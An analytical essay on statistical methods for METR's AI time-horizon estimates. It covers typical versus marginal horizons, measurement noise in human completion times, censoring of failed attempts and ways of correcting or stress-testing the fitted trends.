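
The terms "typical" and "marginal" entered the debate about time horizons through the statistician Jonas Moss. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted the two-parameter IRT model to METR's results, with this formula for the difficulty of each task:

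$$b_i = \alpha + \kappa \log t_i + u_i$$

The difficulty $b_i$ of task $i$ increases linearly with the logarithm of its recorded time $t_i$, and the random residual $u_i$ lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. The model treats the recorded times as exact. Moss had no access to the individual baselines and warned that the resulting intervals are too narrow.

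The model also ties each AI's ability $\theta_j$ to its release date. Moss tried four shapes for that trend: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. They fit almost equally well, with the same average squared error in the predicted probabilities (0.067), but their forecasts differ widely. The straight line reaches a 50% horizon of one month in September 2028 on average and 125 years in July 2032. The quadratic reaches those horizons in November 2027 and December 2029, while the levelling curve almost never reaches a month. Thomas Kwa, lead author on METR's original paper, replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit better with the early AIs included. Moss refitted all four shapes to the full data and still could not tell which was best.

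The argument began with a result about 80% success. Moss estimated that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's paper gave about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's number to be roughly a typical horizon and concluded that METR had overstated by about an order of magnitude the length of task on which users can expect 80% success.

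Kwa answered under Moss's post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task recorded at a given length and never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot produce a typical horizon. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. A model with a separate difficulty term has to average over that term to get a marginal rate, but without one, the fitted curve's shape should already reflect the scatter in difficulty.

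Moss withdrew the claim that METR reports typical horizons, but did not accept that it reports marginal ones. Moss argued that a marginal rate requires integrating over the random differences between tasks, which METR's method never does, so its 80% horizon is "something else entirely". Barry replied that models that include these random differences do need the integration, but that METR's simpler model comes close to the marginal answer without it.

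### What the plain fit absorbs

Kwa and Barry are right that the integration is unnecessary in a plain logistic regression. Tasks recorded as taking about an hour already include easy and hard ones, and the regression fits their pooled success rate. Researchers elsewhere in statistics also commonly model a population average directly instead of deriving it from a model of individual differences, according to *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016).

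Moss has a point about the curve's shape. *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* explains the problem for trials in which each patient has their own logistic curve. The average of those curves is shallower than the individual ones and generally has no simple formula, so a logistic curve can only approximate it. When the scatter is normal, the approximation is accurate to about one percentage point. Other departures from the logistic shape matter more. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explained that a two-parameter curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so an AI that improves on tasks it usually fails can get a *lower* 80% horizon.

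Fitting curves with fewer assumptions gives an estimate of how much the shape matters. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tried several alternatives, including a rolling average of success rates over tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2 between methods, and for recent AIs the alternatives raised it by up to 100%. If the success rate on a random task fell below 80% at lengths ten or twenty times shorter than METR reports, a rolling average should show it.

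These results count against Moss's marginal horizon because it estimates the same quantity as METR's fit. Moss's model treats recorded times as exact, so the residual $u_i$ contains timing errors as well as real differences in difficulty. Averaging over $u_i$ therefore gives the recorded-time curve, which a plain logistic regression also estimates. Two estimates of the same curve should not give horizons of 0.8 and 15 minutes, which differ by a factor of 19.

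Moss's estimate of the scatter also looks too small to explain the gap. If the residuals are normal and all tasks have the same discrimination, averaging over the residuals can shorten the 80% horizon by at most about 0.84 standard deviations. Moss's standard deviation is a factor of 4.7, so the most this could shorten the horizon is a factor of about 3.7, but Moss's typical and marginal horizons differ by a factor of 26. The rest must come from another part of the model, possibly the discrimination $a_i$, which Moss allowed to vary from task to task. An AI's success rate on a task with very low discrimination stays near 50% over a huge range of lengths, so a large share of such tasks would keep the average below 80% until the tasks became very short. Kwa also wrote that he was unsure why the marginal horizon was so low.

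METR's horizons are not strictly "marginal", as Kwa himself noted, because the slope of METR's fitted curve reflects timing errors as well as differences between tasks. Removing the errors would make the slope steeper and give the marginal curve, which is the one METR wants. Removing the differences too would make it steeper still and give the typical curve. Kwa expected the 80% horizon to rise at each step. The frontier AI in the worked example is an exception when the errors are removed, because classical error also pushes high horizons upward.

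Moss expected the gap between typical and marginal horizons to shrink in a model that allowed for timing errors. Barry had already built a Bayesian model that handles estimated times separately, and its marginal 80% horizons for leading AIs were about twice METR's. Korenblit later added timing errors to Moss's model.

Most users should want the timing errors removed and the difficulty offsets kept, because the errors are a fault in the dataset that better timing would reduce, while the offsets are real differences between tasks. A manager who gives an AI a job that takes people an hour usually doesn't know whether it is unusually hard for AIs, so they should expect the marginal success rate. The typical rate is useful to someone who can recognise and set aside such tasks, or who wants to study how steeply success falls with task length with other sources of difficulty held fixed.

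### Matching the target to the use

**Predicting a new benchmark task.** If METR adds a task of the same kind and times it in the same way, the uncorrected recorded-time curve is the right one. The analyst can choose between versions of the curve by hiding some tasks, fitting each version to the rest and predicting the hidden results. METR did this by hiding one task family at a time, and found that a logistic curve with a common slope for all AIs predicted best among the methods it tried. Nguyen and Fithian improved on it by also letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time.

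This test can't show whether a correction for timing error has worked. The hidden tasks have noisy times too, so a curve that correctly relates success to true time should predict them slightly worse than the naive curve does. "Timed in the same way" is also a strict condition. Barry defines the horizon using tasks with timed baselines, and expects different 80% horizons for tasks with estimated times because the estimates add more noise. An analyst needs the marginal curve to predict success on a job whose average human time is well established.

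**Comparing AIs.** If the AIs attempted the same tasks and share a slope, all three curves rank them identically at both 50% and 80%, so the ranking needs no correction. The size of the lead does vary: on a log scale, it is $1/r$ times as large on the recorded-time curve as on the marginal and typical curves, which agree at 50%. Comparisons between suites that used different timing methods need horizons in true time, because each suite has its own $r$. If the slopes differ, one AI can lead at 50% and another at 80%, and the analyst has to decide which success rate matters. Kwa advises against reading anything into a lead of 10% or 20%, because the uncertainty is much larger.

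**Extrapolating a trend.** Choosing between typical and marginal horizons changes the forecast dates but not the doubling time, as long as the slope and the scatter stay the same from one AI to the next. Under Moss's straight-line trend, the typical 80% horizon reaches one month in February 2029. The marginal one reaches it 20 months later, in October 2030, because the trend takes that long to grow by the factor of 26 that separates the two horizons. If that factor is an overestimate, so is the delay.

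Classical timing error, by contrast, can change the doubling time. When ErnestScribbler propagated the uncertainty in human times to METR's trend, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

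## Measuring how noisy human completion times are

To correct a horizon for timing error, an analyst first needs to know how large the error is. The spread of several people's times on the same task shows how noisy one attempt is, but the error can't be estimated from a single recorded time.

### Estimating the noise from repeated baselines

Let $T_{ik}$ be the time of the $k$-th successful baseliner on task $i$, and let $m_i$ be the logarithm of the task's true time. The simplest model is

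$$\ln T_{ik} = m_i + e_{ik}$$

where the noise $e_{ik}$ averages zero and has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every task. The logarithms are natural ones, as in METR's own noise figures, and dividing a standard deviation by 0.69 converts it to doublings. The noise includes differences in skill between people as well as luck within one attempt, such as looking in the right file first. The data can't separate the two, because nobody can attempt the same task afresh a second time.

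METR records the geometric mean of the successful completion times for each task, so the logarithm of the recorded time is the average of the log times. If the $n_i$ successful attempts on task $i$ have independent errors and each log time has variance $\sigma^2$, their average has variance $\sigma^2/n_i$. The average of four attempts therefore has half the standard deviation of a single attempt.

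To estimate $\sigma$, the analyst measures how far each log time lies from the average for its task, $\bar y_i$, and pools the results over all tasks:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\sum_i \sum_k (\ln T_{ik} - \bar y_i)^2}{\sum_i (n_i - 1)}$$

The denominator, called the degrees of freedom, is smaller than the number of attempts because each task's average lies closer to its own attempts than the true time does. The adjustment is large when tasks have few attempts; with two per task, dividing by the number of attempts instead would halve the estimated variance. A task with only one success adds nothing to either sum, but the pooled $\hat\sigma^2$ still gives the variance of its recorded time.

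Estimated times need a second calculation, which uses tasks that have both an estimate and successful baselines. Let $d_i$ be the log of the estimate minus the average log baseline. The baselines are noisy too, so if the two kinds of error are independent, the variance of $d_i$ is $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma^2/n_i$, where $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of the error in an estimate. Subtracting the baselines' share and averaging over $N$ tasks gives

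$$\hat\sigma_g^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(d_i^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{n_i}\right)$$

This assumes that the estimates are right on average. If the $d_i$ clearly average above or below zero, the estimates are systematically too long or too short, and the analyst should subtract that average before squaring.

### Three invented tasks

| Task | Successful baselines | Recorded time | Sum of squared deviations | Earlier estimate |
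|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 min, 40 min | 20 min | 0.96 | 30 min |
| B | 30 min, 1 h, 2 h | 1 h | 0.96 | 20 min |
| C | 4 h, 6 h 15 min | 5 h | 0.10 | 15 h |

Each attempt on task A is a factor of 2 from the recorded time, so the deviations are plus and minus ln 2, or 0.69, and their squares add up to 0.96. The sums of squares for the three tasks total 2.02. Seven attempts on three tasks leave four degrees of freedom, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is 2.02/4 = 0.51 and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.71, a factor of 2.0. Dividing by seven would give a $\hat\sigma$ of 0.54, a factor of 1.7. The recorded time of task B has a standard deviation of 0.71/√3 = 0.41, and those of A and C have 0.50.

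The estimates are too high by a factor of 1.5 for task A, too low by a factor of 3 for B and too high by a factor of 3 for C. The natural logarithms of these errors are 0.41, −1.10 and 1.10, and their squares average 0.86. Noise in the baselines accounts for 0.22 of that on average. The remaining 0.63 gives $\hat\sigma_g$ = 0.80, a factor of 2.2. An analyst who treated the baselines as exact would have reported 0.93, a factor of 2.5.

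Three tasks are far too few to estimate $\sigma$ precisely. With four degrees of freedom and normal noise, the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ runs from 0.43 to 2.0. The relative standard error of $\hat\sigma$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{2\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom, so 50 degrees of freedom would reduce it to about 10%.

### METR's figures

Alexander Barry did both calculations on METR's data in March 2026. For a single baseline, $\sigma$ was 0.78, which puts 80% of attempts within a factor of 2.7 of the true time. For an estimate, $\sigma$ was 1.05, which puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 3.8. Barry rounds these factors to 3 and 4.

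| Source of the recorded time | Standard deviation (natural log) | In doublings | 80% lie within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Estimate | 1.05 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

The worked example assumes 1.5 doublings of noise for every task, which matches METR's figure for estimated times. Timed tasks are less noisy. They typically had about four attempts, and about half of the attempts on longer tasks succeeded, so two successes is a reasonable guess for a typical timed task. With two successes, an estimate has 3.6 times the variance of a timed value.

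A separate analysis supports the figure for baselines. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor multiplies horizons by that factor too, so the spread between people is about ln 2.3, or 0.83 in natural log units.

The figure for estimates is less certain. METR's staff wrote the estimates before anyone timed the tasks, so the baselines can't have influenced them. But Barry used the baselines as a "source of truth" and did not say whether the 1.05 excludes their noise. If it includes that noise, and each of these tasks had two successful baselines, the noise in the estimates alone is 0.89. Korenblit, who added timing errors to Moss's model, used 1.25, which gives about twice the variance of 0.89. That value was based on a comment by Barry that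 about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of 3 of the baseline.

### Slow attempts and heavy tails

A standard deviation fully describes the noise only if the shape of its distribution is known. Barry assumed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times are normally distributed, and judged the fit passable. The size of the noise did not clearly change with task length.

Korenblit found that the log times have a heavy right tail, meaning that even on a log scale, a few baseliners take far longer than the others on the same task. The skewness, which measures asymmetry, was +1.09, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are, was 8.2. Both are 0 for a normal distribution.

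Korenblit then compared three distributions by how well each predicted baselines left out of the fit. Student's t-distribution scored −1,097.5, the log-normal −1,164.9 and the Weibull −1,219.3 (higher is better). Moss had suggested the Weibull, a common choice for waiting times, but the logarithm of a Weibull variable always has a longer tail on the left. Student's t allows more extreme values than the normal distribution, so it fits the outliers in the log times, but it is symmetric and can't fit their skew to the right.

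Outliers have a large effect when tasks have two or three attempts each. If a fourth person finished task B in 8 hours, its recorded time would rise from 60 minutes to 101, and $\hat\sigma$ for all three tasks would rise from 0.71 to 1.03. Because of the heavy tail, $\hat\sigma$ is about twice as uncertain as the formula for normal noise implies. The skew also affects recorded times, because most small groups of baseliners include nobody from the slow tail and have a slightly short average, while the few that include such a person have one that is much too long.

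A t-distribution gives less weight to an attempt that lies far from the others. Whether this is appropriate depends on why the time was long. If the baseliner forgot to stop the clock, the recorded time is not evidence about the task. But if 1 in 20 qualified people get stuck for a day, their times belong in the population average.

### The tasks without measured times

The two noise levels mostly apply to tasks of different lengths. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 6 of 14 (43%) had measured times in METR's older suite, but only 5 of 31 (16%) do in the January 2026 suite. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, experts estimated the times for 29% of that whole suite, or about 66 tasks. If those include the 26 long tasks without measured times, the other 40 make up only about a fifth of the shorter tasks.

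METR timed the 66 very short tasks at the bottom of the axis in a different way. Barry treats their times as exact because noise in them hardly affects the horizons of interest. The noise is then close to zero for tasks of a few seconds, about 0.8 doublings for a typical timed task and 1.5 doublings for most tasks above eight hours. Noise that grows with task length exaggerates recent progress, as the earlier calculation with 1 and 2 doublings showed.

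Recorded times also change when METR rechecks them. In the January update, METR kept 155 tasks from the older suite and revised the human times of 26, about one in six. That is a high rate for values that the standard fit treats as exact, although some of these revisions accompanied a change to the task itself and so do not reflect measurement error alone.

Barry's noise levels come mainly from the easier part of the suite. Only tasks with at least two successes contribute to the 0.78, and few long tasks have any. The 1.05 has a more serious limitation, because it comes from tasks that someone completed, while METR needs estimates mostly for tasks that nobody attempted or nobody completed. An expert may well judge a two-hour debugging job more accurately than a 20-hour research project with no known solution. If so, 1.05 is too low for the tasks that determine frontier AIs' horizons.

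### Errors that averaging does not remove

The variance $\sigma^2/n$ shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, but this depends on the model's assumption that errors are independent and average zero. If everyone who attempts a task shares an error with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, perhaps because METR recruited them all from the same group, the variance of the recorded time is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma^2/n$. Repeated baselines let us estimate only $\sigma$, because a shared error shifts all the times equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

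*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a reanalysis of METR's human baselines, argues that the recorded times are too short because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. Weaker baseliners would presumably also finish if they had unlimited time, but they would take longer.

A simple model gives the possible size of this bias. If log times are normal and everyone slower than some cutoff fails, the successful attempts average

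$$E(\ln T \mid \text{success}) = m - \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $z$ is the point at which $\Phi(z)$ equals the share who succeed. If half succeed, the average is 0.80 standard deviations too low. With $\sigma$ = 0.78, the recorded time is too short by a factor of 1.9. METR's human data imply a success rate of only 22% on 16-hour tasks, according to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, and at that rate the factor is 2.9.

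The cutoff also makes the spread look smaller than it is. When the slower half of attempts fail, the standard deviation of the remaining times is only 60% of the full $\sigma$. An observed standard deviation of 0.78 would then mean a full $\sigma$ of 1.29, and the recorded time would be too short by a factor of 2.8 even at a 50% success rate.

These figures are close to a worst case, because they assume that slowness causes every failure. Someone who misreads the instructions and submits the wrong file after 20 minutes might otherwise have been quick. There is also a case for excluding people who fail if the intended population is engineers who can do the task, because someone who could never finish it is outside that population. The recorded time then describes the strongest baseliners for each task, who may differ from task to task.

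METR has played down its human success rates because, it says, baseliners had too little incentive to complete long tasks. But someone who quits after 4 hours still shows that they would have needed more than 4 hours. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Its contribution to the likelihood is the probability of taking longer than the quitting time, while a success contributes the probability density at its exact completion time.

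If one person completes a task in 1 hour and another gives up after 4 hours, METR's rule assigns the task a time of 1 hour. With $\sigma$ = 0.78, the most probable true time given both attempts is about 2.5 hours. ErnestScribbler gets higher horizons when counting failed attempts, which reflects the same kind of adjustment. The method assumes that people quit for reasons unrelated to how much work remained. Those who quit because they had made no progress would probably have needed even longer than the model implies.

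METR expects its recorded times to be too long, because its baseliners lack the context of professionals who do such work every day. The argument about failed attempts implies that the times are too short, but it compares successful baseliners with all baseliners, not with those professionals. Recorded times can therefore be too long for professionals and too short for baseliners as a whole, so an analyst has to choose the population before calling either difference an error.

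Baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, but METR notes that those who attempted software tasks had more than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. A cybersecurity task may therefore have a longer recorded time than a software task even if equally experienced people would take the same time on both. For some tasks, METR uses the time from a quality-assurance test, in which someone checks that the task works. A tester who has already read the solution may be much faster than someone who hasn't.

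ErnestScribbler singled out the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger baseliners. This bias would grow with task length, so it could change the doubling time.

If the people assigned to a task are 5% faster with each doubling of its true time, then over the ten doublings from 1 minute to 17 hours they come to need 40% less time than the intended population. Each true doubling appears as only 0.93 doublings in the recorded times, so a true doubling time of 4 months looks like 4.3 months. Dropping failed attempts biases the result in the same direction if fewer people succeed at longer tasks. Both biases make progress look slower than it is, whereas classical noise makes it look faster.

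ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data to do so. A record of who attempted which task would be enough for a model that also includes each person's speed:

$$\ln T_{ik} = m_i - s_k + e_{ik}$$

Here $s_k$ is positive for someone who is faster than average. If the same people attempt both easy and hard tasks, the model can estimate who is fast from the tasks they share and adjust the other times accordingly. If METR's strongest engineers attempted only the hardest tasks and shared none with the other engineers, the data can't separate a fast person from a short task.

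### Testing whether guesses are classical or Berkson

The type of error in estimated times can matter more than the size, because Berkson error does not bias the 50% horizon. Barry's SIMEX calculation assumes that the error in these estimates is classical, and it lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40% in METR's standard model.

Tasks with both an estimate and a baseline can help show whether the error in the estimates is Berkson or classical. The analyst plots log baseline time against log estimate and fits a line. If the error is Berkson, tasks estimated at 16 hours average 16 hours, so the slope is 1. If the error is classical, the slope is the reliability ratio of the estimates, which is below 1. The baselines go on the vertical axis because noise in the outcome variable does not bias the slope of a fitted line. A slope between the reliability ratio and 1 suggests that experts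 partly adjust their extreme guesses, and the analyst can multiply by the fitted slope instead of choosing between the two models.

If true times have a standard deviation of 4 doublings and estimates have METR's noise of 1.5 doublings, the slope under classical error is 0.87. The test then needs about 90 tasks, with two baselines each, to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing that slope from 1.

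The choice of tasks can also bias the result. Among tasks estimated at 16 hours, people are more likely to complete those that really take 6 hours than those that take 40. If only completed tasks enter the plot, the baselines at the long end are too short and the slope falls below 1, even if the experts' estimates are calibrated. To avoid this, METR would need to choose tasks for timing at random within each range of estimated lengths and treat abandoned attempts as censored.

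Experts could also give a range for each task that they expect to contain the true time in 80% of cases. These ranges would give each task its own noise level, and comparing them with later baselines would show whether the experts know how uncertain they are. Asking two experts about the same task is cheaper but less informative, because the gap between their answers doesn't reveal errors they share, such as overlooking the same difficulty.

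### Dividing a budget between tasks and baselines

METR can spend money on more tasks or on more baselines for each task. Two things make a task's position a poor guide to how an AI will do on it: the timing noise, with variance $\sigma^2/n$, and the difficulty offset, with variance $\sigma_v^2$. As a simplification, the random error in a horizon based on $N$ tasks has a variance proportional to

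$$\frac{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma^2/n}{N}$$

If building a task costs $c_t$ and one baseline costs $c_b$, a budget pays for $N = \text{budget}/(c_t + n\,c_b)$ tasks. The variance is then smallest at

$$n = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_v}\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_b}}$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.78 and offsets of 1.5 doublings, or 1.04 in natural logarithms, the first factor is 0.75. The best number of baselines per task is then 1.5 if building a task costs as much as four baselines, and 3 if it costs as much as 16. For long tasks, a baseline may cost more than building the task. The formula then gives less than one baseline per task, so METR should build more tasks and time only some of them.

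This calculation covers random error but not bias, which extra tasks do not reduce. Removing the bias requires either many baselines on every task or a good estimate of $\sigma$ to correct the fit, which takes far fewer baselines. Each success after the first on a task adds one degree of freedom, so about 50 extra successes, spread over tasks of all lengths, would be enough to estimate $\sigma$ to within about 10% if the noise were normal, or 20% with tails as heavy as Korenblit found.

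METR could also get more from the estimates it already has. Once a task has any successful baselines, METR records their average and ignores the earlier estimate. If the estimate is unbiased and its error is independent, the estimate carries 0.78²/1.05² = 0.55 times as much information as one baseline. Averaging the two, weighted by precision, reduces the standard deviation from 0.78 to 0.63 without any new baselines.

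### What long baselines cost

The cost of a baseline rises faster than the length of the task because fewer people succeed at longer tasks. At a success rate of 22%, METR needs 4.5 attempts on average for one success. If each attempt at a 16-hour task takes 16 hours, one success takes about 73 hours of skilled work, or $7,300 at an illustrative rate of $100 an hour. One success on each of 26 such tasks would take about 1,900 hours, nearly a working year. Attempts would cost less if people quit early, but METR would learn less from them.

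For much longer tasks, measuring this noise would take too many hours of human work to be practical. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extrapolates METR's human success rates to about 3% for tasks of one month. At that rate, with a working month of 167 hours, one success would take more than 5,000 hours. Better-paid or better-matched baseliners would probably succeed far more often, so this figure reflects METR's recruitment as much as the tasks themselves. Even at a 50% success rate, though, two successes on one month-long task would take almost 700 hours.

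Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's second suite, released in November 2026, are estimates. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining in a separate appendix. Some of the new tasks also call for judgment that no program can score. In one, the AI designs an evaluation for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff grade the result. A baseline for such a task would take up the grader's time as well as the baseliner's.

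If nearly every long task has an estimated time, and METR's estimates are no better for week-long tasks than for hour-long ones, the noise at the frontier is at least the 1.5 doublings of the worked example. Errors that the estimators share are then a bigger concern than random ones. If a few researchers all overestimated week-long tasks by a factor of 2, the measured horizons of the AIs that reach those tasks would double, and comparing the researchers' estimates with each other would not reveal the error.

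Timing people on a random sample of the long tasks would measure the estimators' shared bias. With one successful baseline on each of 20 tasks, and METR's two noise levels, the average gap between estimate and baseline has a standard error of 0.29 in natural log units. That determines the bias to within a factor of 1.8, with 95% confidence. If each task takes 16 hours and 22% of attempts succeed, the sample would require about 1,450 hours of work.

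## Checking how much the noise could matter

An analyst without the budget for new baselines can refit the existing data in several ways and see how much the horizons change. The usual checks are to cap the long tasks, drop the estimated times, fit one slope to all AIs, or perturb the times at random. These checks are quick to run, but none corrects the bias, and a common way of perturbing the times at random makes it worse.

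### Capping the long tasks

Most of the longest recorded times are too long, so Barry lowered every time above 8 hours to 8 hours and fitted METR's curves again. This changed few tasks (19, by Cotra's count). The 50% horizons of recent AIs fell by 10% to 15%, while those of older AIs and the 80% horizons changed less.

A fall of that size would lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 10 and 11. Some horizons therefore stayed above 8 hours even with no task longer than that in the data, and Barry took this as a sign that the high values are not caused by a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 long tasks at least some of the time, which helps to explain why its fitted curve is still above 50% at the 8-hour cap.

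The 10% to 15% is not an estimate of the bias, because shortening the recorded times should shorten the horizons even if every original time was exact. A cap also leaves some errors in place and overcorrects others. In the worked example, tasks recorded at 8 hours actually average 4.8 hours, but the cap doesn't change them. Tasks recorded at 30 hours actually average about 15, but the cap cuts them to 8. The cap gives the right average only for tasks recorded at about 14 hours. It also doesn't correct a task that takes 2 hours but is recorded at 6.

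### Dropping the estimated times

METR's public data include a field that marks each task's time as a baseline or an estimate, as Barry pointed out, so removing the estimates takes one line of code. Some of the estimates are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* was written by someone who supplied a task to HCAST, the largest of the three collections in METR's suite. METR's dataset gives 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 hours for the hard version.

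Such a reversal is about what we would expect from METR's own noise figure. If the hard version really takes 1.5 times as long as the easy one, and the two estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural logarithms, a reversal at least this large happens about a quarter of the time. Looking for pairs of tasks in the wrong order is an easy way to check the estimates, and unlike dropping them, it discards no data.

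Dropping the tasks with estimated times removes a lot of data at the long end. Kwa and colleagues had estimates for only 21 of 169 tasks in 2025, but in the January 2026 suite only five tasks of eight hours or more would remain, and any frontier AI's horizon would have to be extrapolated from shorter tasks. The remaining tasks are also a selected group, because someone managed to finish them. If the horizon moves, the analyst can't tell whether the cause is less noise, fewer long tasks or easier tasks.

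Barry's comparison of public and private tasks shows how much removing a few tasks can change a model's horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at 8 hours each. When Barry left out the public tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing the RE-Bench tasks caused almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 does unusually well on them, and it succeeded every time on one that its predecessor never solved. Barry found no sign that it had memorised them. A 40% fall after removing the tasks with estimated times would therefore be weak evidence that those estimates were wrong.

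The timed tasks have measurement error too. The HCAST contributor gives the example of one task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100. If both have successful baselines, their recorded times will be about the same, presumably because people who would need 60 hours never finish.

### One slope for every AI

METR's standard fit gives each AI its own slope. Barry also fitted a version in which all AIs share one slope. Based on the percentages in that analysis, this change alone lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes and raises its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to 1 hour 35 minutes. About 30% of the 12-hour figure therefore depended on a slope that the data for this AI barely constrain.

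There is a good case for the shared slope that doesn't depend on noise. Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on task families left out of the fit, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The exception, one of the three measures that score the 50% horizon directly, weights every task equally.

The check can't show whether timing noise or a few careless failures on easy tasks made the separate slope shallow. Noise flattens the shared slope too, so under the normal model the 50% horizons keep their full outward bias. If newer AIs really have shallower or steeper curves than older ones, sharing a slope adds another error, mostly to the 80% horizons.

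### Perturbing the times at random

In a perturbation test, the analyst multiplies each recorded time by a random factor, refits the curves, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results shows how sensitive a horizon or a trend is to errors of that size.

METR's first paper relied mainly on the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks but doesn't change their times. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240, and projected that a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The trend hardly changed when they varied the regularization (a penalty on steep slopes), the weighting of tasks or the type of regression. Tests like these don't account for a change in the trend, which Kwa and colleagues warned could happen. With a horizon of about 40 hours in late 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-month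 horizon would arrive by mid-2027, a year before the start of their range.

Barry added noise to the recorded times, about as much as they already contained. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose on average, and in 95% of the simulated datasets the change ranged from none to a 150% increase. The noise already in the recorded times has presumably had a similar effect on the published horizon, so this result shows the direction and rough size of the bias. SIMEX, a correction method that adds noise on purpose, builds on the same reasoning.

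The mistake is to read the perturbed times as possible *true* times. It seems natural to say that a task recorded at 16 hours, give or take a factor of about 3, might really take 5 hours or 50, and to draw values centred on 16 hours. But the recorded time already contains one error, and the draw adds another:

$$w' = w + u' = x + u + u'$$

Here $x$ is the log of the true time, $u$ is the error in the recorded time $w$, and $u'$ is the simulated error. The draws are more spread out than the recorded times, which are already more spread out than the true times.

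The analyst has to draw each task's true time around a value closer to the suite's average than the recorded time is. In the worked example, the 16-hour task is 6.9 doublings above the average of 8 minutes. Multiplying by $r$ = 0.877 reduces this to 6.1 doublings above the average, or 8.9 hours. The draws around that value have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r}\,\sigma_u$ = 1.4 doublings.

| A task recorded at 16 hours | Draws centred on 16 hours | Draws from the true times given 16 hours |
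|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 h | 8.9 h |
| Middle 80% of draws | 4.2 to 61 h | 2.6 to 31 h |
| Share above 16 hours | 50% | 27% |
| Share above 64 hours | 9% | 2% |

When an analyst makes the wrong kind of draw for every task, the variance of the noise doubles and the reliability ratio falls from 0.877 to 0.78. The frontier AI's fitted horizon then rises from 12 hours to about 21, further from the true 6.9. The intervals also widen, which makes the result look suitably cautious even though the estimate is worse.

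Shrinking the draws is necessary, but it doesn't remove the bias by itself. If the analyst draws each task's time from the correct distribution given $w$, without looking at how the AI did, and then fits the success curve to the draws, the 50% horizon is still 12 hours, the same as in the naive fit. The draws have the same spread as the true times, but their random part is unrelated to the AI's successes. Among tasks recorded at 16 hours, the AI actually succeeds more often on those that are truly short.

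The draw therefore has to take the AI's results into account as well. If the frontier AI attempts the 16-hour task once and succeeds, the average true time (on the log scale) falls from 8.9 hours to 5.4. If it fails, the average rises to 13 hours.

| Times used in the fit | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True times | 6.9 h | 4.0 months |
| Recorded times | 12 h | 3.5 months |
| Draws centred on the recorded times | 21 h | 3.1 months |
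| Shrunken draws that ignore the AIs' results | 12 h | 3.5 months |
| Shrunken draws that use the AIs' results | 6.9 h | 4.0 months |

To make the last kind of draw, the analyst needs a success curve to work out how informative a pass or a fail is. But fitting that curve requires the draws, so the analyst has to estimate the two together, as Bayesian models do.

### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published the most recent attempt to carry timing uncertainty through METR's whole calculation. ErnestScribbler treated the recorded times as uncertain, whether they came from a few baselines or a guess, and recomputed the horizons and the doubling time.

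This changed the doubling time by less than 10% and made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. If the timing uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty METR already counts, and the 14% refers to widths on the log scale, the timing uncertainty adds about 30% to the variance. The increase is modest because random errors in individual times partly cancel across many tasks.

ErnestScribbler says the method propagates the uncertainty but doesn't specify whether the simulated times were centred on the recorded times or shrunk toward the average. If the very short tasks have no noise and a typical timed task has two successes, METR's noise figures imply an average noise variance of about 0.9 squared doublings across the January suite. With the worked example's spread of true times, draws centred on the recorded times would then shorten the doubling time by about 5%, and shrunken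 draws made without using the AIs' results would leave it unchanged. Both effects are within ErnestScribbler's 10%, so the reported results don't show which kind of draw was used.

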